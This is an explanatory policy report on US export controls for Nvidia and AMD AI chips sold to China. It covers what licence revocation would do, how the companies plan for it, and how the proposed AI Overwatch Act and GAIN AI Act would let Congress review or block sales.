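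After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. This is a reason to treat any spoken assurance about chips with caution until BIS issues a rule or a licence.

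### How Nvidia and AMD plan for revocation

Nvidia deals with the risk of a sudden halt in sales to China mainly by leaving those sales out of its forecasts. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, or about $2.2 billion. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China, enough to push revenue outside that range. Because the forecast excluded these sales, a sudden halt would only have removed revenue that the forecast had not counted.

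AMD includes some China sales in its forecasts, such as the $100 million it expected for early 2026. At the end of 2025, it sold MI308s there that it had already written off, which let it reverse about $360 million of the earlier charge. A company that writes off chips after a halt can thus recover part of the charge if permission returns while customers still want the chips.

Order terms can shift the risk to the buyer. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay in full for H200s when they ordered, with no right to cancel or get a refund. In some cases they could offer insurance or assets as security instead. Nvidia disputed the report and said it would never require customers to pay for products they did not receive.

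On the reported terms, the Shanghai company would pay $1.35 billion for 50,000 chips and could lose the money if BIS revoked the licence or Beijing refused entry, whereas Nvidia says it would be left with the chips itself. Which company bears the loss would depend on how the contract's clause on deliveries stopped by a government is worded.

The other way for Nvidia to limit losses is to control production. It made H20s in advance and had to write them off. It reportedly stopped making H200s in March 2026 while it waited for Beijing to act. H200s are also safer to hold than H20s because customers outside China have bought them, though the best time to sell the stock to those customers has passed.

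In November 2026 Nvidia created a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle reported. Until then, Huang had handled much of this work himself.

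The committee will probably spend more time on rented computing than on H200 licences. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Licensed sales to China at the October quarter's pace would be worth $9.6 billion a year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects unmet demand for newer chips to make up for any loss, which is plausible while Nvidia sells everything it can make.

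### What would happen to approved H200s

BIS had approved the sale of 579,868 H200s by May 2026. If Nvidia's only licensed sales were the roughly 89,000 in the October quarter, about 491,000 chips worth $13.3 billion would still be unsold. The effect of a policy change on each chip would depend on the legal step BIS took and where the chip was at the time.

If BIS only restored the presumption of denial, the existing licences would remain valid and Nvidia could resume shipping under them. BIS would refuse most buyers still waiting for new licences. To stop shipments under the existing licences as well, BIS would have to suspend or revoke them.

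| Where the chip is | What revocation could do |
|---|---|
| Taiwan or the United States | Stop the export |
| On a ship or aircraft | Let BIS order its return or unloading |
| Hong Kong, still owned by Nvidia | Stop Nvidia from handing it over |
| Hong Kong, owned by the Chinese buyer | Make further transfers unlawful under US rules, with little means of enforcement |
| A data centre on the mainland | Nothing that would get the chip back |

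Nvidia would have trouble recovering the 25 percent tariff on chips in the United States for testing if the importer had already paid it. Exporting the chips does not entitle the importer to a refund. Nvidia could sell them to American customers, whose purchases are normally exempt, but it would have to persuade customs officers to refund the duty on chips it had originally declared for re-export.

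Most of the chips seem to have been exported already. AsiaOne reported that roughly 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, which the EAR treat as part of China, so their export is probably complete. But a licence also covers transfers within a country, so BIS could still forbid Nvidia to deliver any chips it owns there. Nvidia would almost certainly obey, because it depends on American licences for much larger markets.

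BIS has far less power over chips that Chinese companies have already bought. Hong Kong's government does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, and a buyer could move its chips to the mainland as soon as Beijing allowed it. The United States could punish the buyer by adding it to the Entity List or refusing it future chips. Whether Washington can keep the Hong Kong stock off the mainland therefore depends largely on who owns the chips, which neither Nvidia nor BIS has published.

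## How Congress would limit or review sales

BIS can approve or revoke an H200 licence without a vote in Congress, though lawmakers can demand records, question officials and executives, and change the law. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have put into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, would give Congress 30 days to stop a sale. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill's text came out on December 8, 2026, and neither chamber had voted on it as of December 9.

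### What Congress can do now

Congress can use ECRA to demand and publish licensing records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, did in November 2026. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. But the process is slow. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren asked for the H200 records in December 2025, and the public didn't see the figures until almost eleven months later, when BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

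Committees can also hold hearings, which can embarrass a company or an official but do not stop shipments. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on December 3, 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee scheduled a closed session with him for December 10. Senators also voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he misses a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China. The Banking Committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, wants Nvidia's directors to testify too, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

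To stop a sale against the president's wishes, Congress has to pass a law and may have to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

### The versions of the AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30. Two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Warren, joined him.

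Mast's bill gives Congress a fast way to block a sale but does not ban any chip permanently. Banks's bill bans the most powerful chips with no end date but gives Congress only notice of other sales. The negotiators seem to have combined the two and put a time limit on the ban. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months and a 30-day window for blocking licences for other advanced chips.

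Reporting on the negotiated text has focused on those two clauses. The introduced bills show what the sponsors wanted in the other clauses, including on existing licences, but the negotiators may have changed those too.

### Which chips the act covers

Both introduced bills cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. They also cover any chip that exchanges data with its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, whatever its TPP. This memory threshold covers Nvidia's H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 but a memory speed of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the House bill as covering every processor at or above the H20's level.

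The Senate bill puts the strongest of these chips in a "restricted" class that BIS may not license. A chip is in this class if its TPP is at least 21,000, the limit BIS also uses for case-by-case review. A chip can also be restricted for high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The density limit is 21, so the H200, at about 19, is just outside the class.

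The bill is stricter for newer chips. It restricts any chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 and has a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if the chip is much weaker than an H200.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment in the Senate bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Notice to Congress | Memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes per second |
| H200 | 15,832 | Notice to Congress | TPP above 4,800 |
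| MI325X | about 20,900 | Notice to Congress | TPP above 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Ban | TPP above 21,000 |
| Imaginary chip launched in 2027 | 5,000 | Ban | New, with TPP above 4,800 |

Nvidia therefore could not design another chip for China near the H200's level. Over time, it could sell only old AI chips and very weak new ones there.

Both bills exclude chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. This exclusion could cover the RTX Pro 5500, which Chinese companies have reportedly ordered in large numbers. If Nvidia sells it only as a workstation card, neither bill would apply, even if buyers then put thousands in a data centre.

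### The ban on Blackwell-class chips

An application to ship a B200 to Beijing already faces a presumption of denial, so the ban would change little for ordinary applicants. It would mainly constrain the president. Officials can now set the presumption aside for a particular sale, or BIS can rewrite its policy in a day, as it did for the H200. The ban would block both options while it lasted, and American negotiators could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi without going back to Congress.

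The ban would also delay what most worried CNAS, that officials would apply the 50 percent cap to Blackwell. If the act became law in mid-December 2026, an 18-month ban would run until mid-June 2028. After that, BIS could license Blackwells under any formula it chose, unless Congress extended the ban. By then Nvidia would probably have been selling Blackwell's successor for well over a year, and the administration could argue, as it did for the H200, that the chip was no longer the best.

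The negotiated bill would also tell the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, former official Chris McGuire told Reuters (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A direct instruction from Congress would give BIS's November rule a stronger legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to drop.

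### What BIS would have to tell Congress

Both introduced bills would require BIS to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a file at least 30 days before it approves a licence for a covered chip. The file would include the application, the number of chips, the buyer's name and every licence condition. The Senate bill would lengthen the wait to 60 days for files that arrive between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually on its summer break.

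BIS would not be allowed to avoid congressional review by issuing a general licence that covers many sales at once. It approved 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, so the committees would have received about one file a week if the rule had been in force.

Officials must also certify several things about each sale, and some of these certifications would be very hard to make honestly.

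The Senate bill requires officials to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is such information. Companies on the list accounted for nearly a third of the chips approved by May, and BIS could hardly approve those sales again unless the Pentagon removed the companies from the list.

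The House bill would also require officials to certify that parts such as high-bandwidth memory are plentiful enough to meet all American demand. Such memory was in short supply in 2026, so read literally, the bill would bar BIS from licensing even an H200 that had been in a warehouse for a year. The Senate bill would require officials to certify only that the sale itself would not reduce what Americans can buy, which they could reasonably do for old stock.

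Officials must also certify that the sale will not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Take the order of 50,000 H200s for the Shanghai cloud company. On the estimates of 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, the ratio before the sale is:

14.4 ÷ 2.0 = 7.2

After the sale it is:

14.4 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 7.0

Any sale to China reduces the lead by some amount, so officials would have to argue that a small reduction does no harm. They could make that argument for each of 21 orders, even though the orders would matter together. Neither introduced bill requires a running total.

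Neither bill sets a maximum number of chips. The US-sales cap would remain a BIS rule that the bureau could raise or abolish. The closest the bills come to a volume limit is a condition on American companies that qualify as "trusted". These companies could send chips to most other countries without some of the licences they need now, but only if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar requirement.

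The certifications would come from the officials who want to approve the sale. The act would become part of ECRA, which bars most lawsuits over BIS's decisions, so probably only Congress could act on a weak certification.

### How Congress would block a sale

The House bill would bar BIS from issuing a licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within 30 days of receiving the file. Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it.

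Opponents of a resolution could not filibuster it in the Senate, because the bill borrows the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales. In the House, however, a resolution gets priority only after a committee has reported it, so a committee chair who favoured the sale could decline to schedule a vote.

Congress would have to pass a resolution well before the licence could be issued to leave time to override a veto. Suppose BIS sends Congress the Shanghai company's file on February 1, 2027, making March 3 the earliest date for the licence. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress delivers its resolution on February 18, the president can wait until March 2 to veto it, and BIS can issue the licence the next day. To leave a week for an override vote, both chambers would have to finish by about February 11, ten days after the file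 arrived.

The Senate bill has no such resolution. Congress would receive the file and have 30 days to review it, but would then have to pass an ordinary law to block the sale.

### Existing licences

Both introduced bills would end every existing licence to export covered chips to Chinese companies on the day the act becomes law. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. The Senate bill calls this strategy the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. It also gives BIS one business day to refuse each application.

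Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely control how long the halt lasted. It could deliver the strategy the day the bill was signed and resume licensing two weeks later, or never deliver one.

Nvidia would have to apply again for the roughly 491,000 approved H200s that it does not appear to have sold. The bills treat Hong Kong as part of China and cover transfers within a country, so Nvidia would also need new licences to hand over any chips it still owns there.

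If negotiators dropped this clause, the act would apply only to future licences, and Nvidia could keep shipping under existing ones until they expired, mostly in 2030.

### One order under each procedure

The table follows the Shanghai company's order for 50,000 H200s, assuming Commerce has delivered its strategy and BIS is ready to approve the sale on February 1, 2027.

| | Current practice | House bill | Senate bill |
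|---|---|---|---|
| Licence granted in May 2026 | Valid until 2030 | Ends when the act becomes law | Ends when the act becomes law |
| What Congress learns in advance | Nothing, unless it asks | Quantity, buyer, conditions and certifications | The same, plus the proposed licence |
| Earliest date for a new licence | February 1 | March 3 | March 3 |
| How Congress can stop it | Ordinary law | Fast-track joint resolution by March 2 | Ordinary law |
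| The same order for B200s | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, then review by Congress | Refusal |

If Congress did nothing, the order would go ahead about a month later than it does now, a short delay compared with the months Beijing has taken to admit chips. The certifications would be a greater burden. Lawmakers could also see the buyer's name before the sale, so a company like New Matrix, with its empty office, would be a riskier customer for Nvidia to propose.

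### Why arms-sale resolutions rarely succeed

The act would apply to chip sales the oversight that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Congress has rarely stopped an arms sale through that process, which suggests that it would seldom stop a chip sale.

Under the 1976 law, the executive branch notifies Congress of large arms sales, and Congress has 15 or 30 days to object, depending on the buyer. Congress could originally block a sale by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that the Constitution requires Congress to send the president any measure that overturns an executive decision, so Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1986.

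A president who has proposed a sale would probably veto a resolution against it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone votes. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate sustained all three vetoes. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by enacting a resolution of disapproval.

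The review still influences arms sales. Reagan removed Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win votes. By custom, the State Department informally tells the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees about major sales before it sends formal notice, and it has often delayed or changed a sale when one of them objected. The AI Overwatch Act does not create a similar informal stage, but one could develop because BIS would have reason to avoid a public fight over every licence.

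The chip review would be stronger than the review of arms sales in one respect, because neither introduced version of the AI Overwatch Act includes an emergency waiver for chips. A president can skip the waiting period for an arms sale by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in 2019.

The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, a Democratic proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, would prohibit exports of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress enacted a resolution approving the sale. A majority in either chamber could then block a sale by not passing the resolution, and Congress would not need to override a presidential veto. But Congress would not find time to pass a resolution for each of the 100 or so applications that BIS expects every year, so the proposal would be close to a ban in practice.

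### The GAIN AI Act

Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have barred chip exports to China and other adversaries while American customers were still waiting for the same chips. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* quotes supporters who did not want small American businesses to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

GAIN AI would have tied exports to Americans' unmet demand for chips, while the US-sales cap is based on how many they have already bought.

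GAIN AI would have become looser as a chip aged, with no limit on the total that China could receive. If no American customer was waiting for H200s, it would have let Nvidia seek licences for its whole stock of about 700,000, whereas the 50 percent cap probably allows between 450,000 and 540,000. GAIN AI would have allowed no Blackwell exports, because many American customers were still waiting for those chips. A 50 percent cap on Blackwell would allow large exports, because Americans have already bought millions of the chips.

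It would also have been hard to apply. It is unclear whether a backlog includes American customers who would pay much less than Chinese buyers, and Nvidia's competitors could have placed orders to delay a sale.

The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, by 77 votes to 20, but the House version left it out. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft as a supporter and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents. Microsoft buys AI chips in very large numbers, so it would have been among the first customers served. Negotiators dropped the proposal, and Trump signed the defence bill on December 18, 2025, the date given in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act the same day.

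The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) points out that BIS put GAIN AI's main principles into the January rule. The clearest example is the certificate that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, but BIS can remove it at any time.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips), and the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026).

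The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give those allies 150 days to align their controls with US ones. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission. McGuire told Reuters that it would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy now. If the bill slowed Chinese chip production, each imported H200 would matter more to Chinese companies because they could get fewer chips at home.

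The defence bill faced opposition over the summer for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

On December 8, negotiators released a common text of more than 4,000 pages, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for final votes, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. Reuters expected that the House could vote the same week. If Congress does not finish before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bills lapse and their sponsors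 have to reintroduce them.

Trump could veto the bill, but he would have to reject the whole annual defence policy to keep control of chip licences. A rule in the defence bill is therefore much more likely to survive than a resolution against one sale. Lee reported in July that Trump had threatened to sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a bill on voter identification. If he neither signs nor vetoes the defence bill, it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, provided Congress is still in session.

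### How the November disclosures affected support

Before November, the chip bills had sponsors from both parties, committee approval in the House and a place in the Senate's plans. But they lacked Scott's agreement, and according to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed.

Scott endorsed the bills on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. A Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described this as the first time he had signalled support for them. Mast had published the licence records two weeks earlier. Lawmakers were also examining Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company under investigation over diverted chips. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

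The Business Times reports that bipartisan criticism of Huang, and doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law, moved lawmakers to back the package. Shepardson and Freifeld also link the bills' momentum to the Megaspeed revelations. The timing of Scott's change of position fits that account, but he is the only lawmaker known to have switched, and there has been no final vote to show how many others did. The licence records probably mattered less than the scandal, though they gave supporters of advance notice a good example of what Congress had missed.

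### The White House, Nvidia and Beijing

The White House has resisted this kind of legislation. It backed Nvidia's campaign against GAIN AI in 2025, and its AI czar criticised the AI Overwatch Act, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Banks presents his bill as support for the president because it would write the January rule's limits into law. That is fair for the Blackwell ban, but the clauses that end existing licences and let Congress review new ones would take away discretion that Trump has used.

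Nvidia has changed its public position. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. Nvidia has less to lose from the act than it had from GAIN AI, now that it has stopped shipping H200s to China, and opposing it while Nvidia's own compliance is under investigation would hurt the company.

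Warren supports all three bills and summed up the tracking bill by saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". She and Banks agree on little else in economic policy, which helps explain why the package could advance in a divided Congress.

China's embassy in Washington objected in July to "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).
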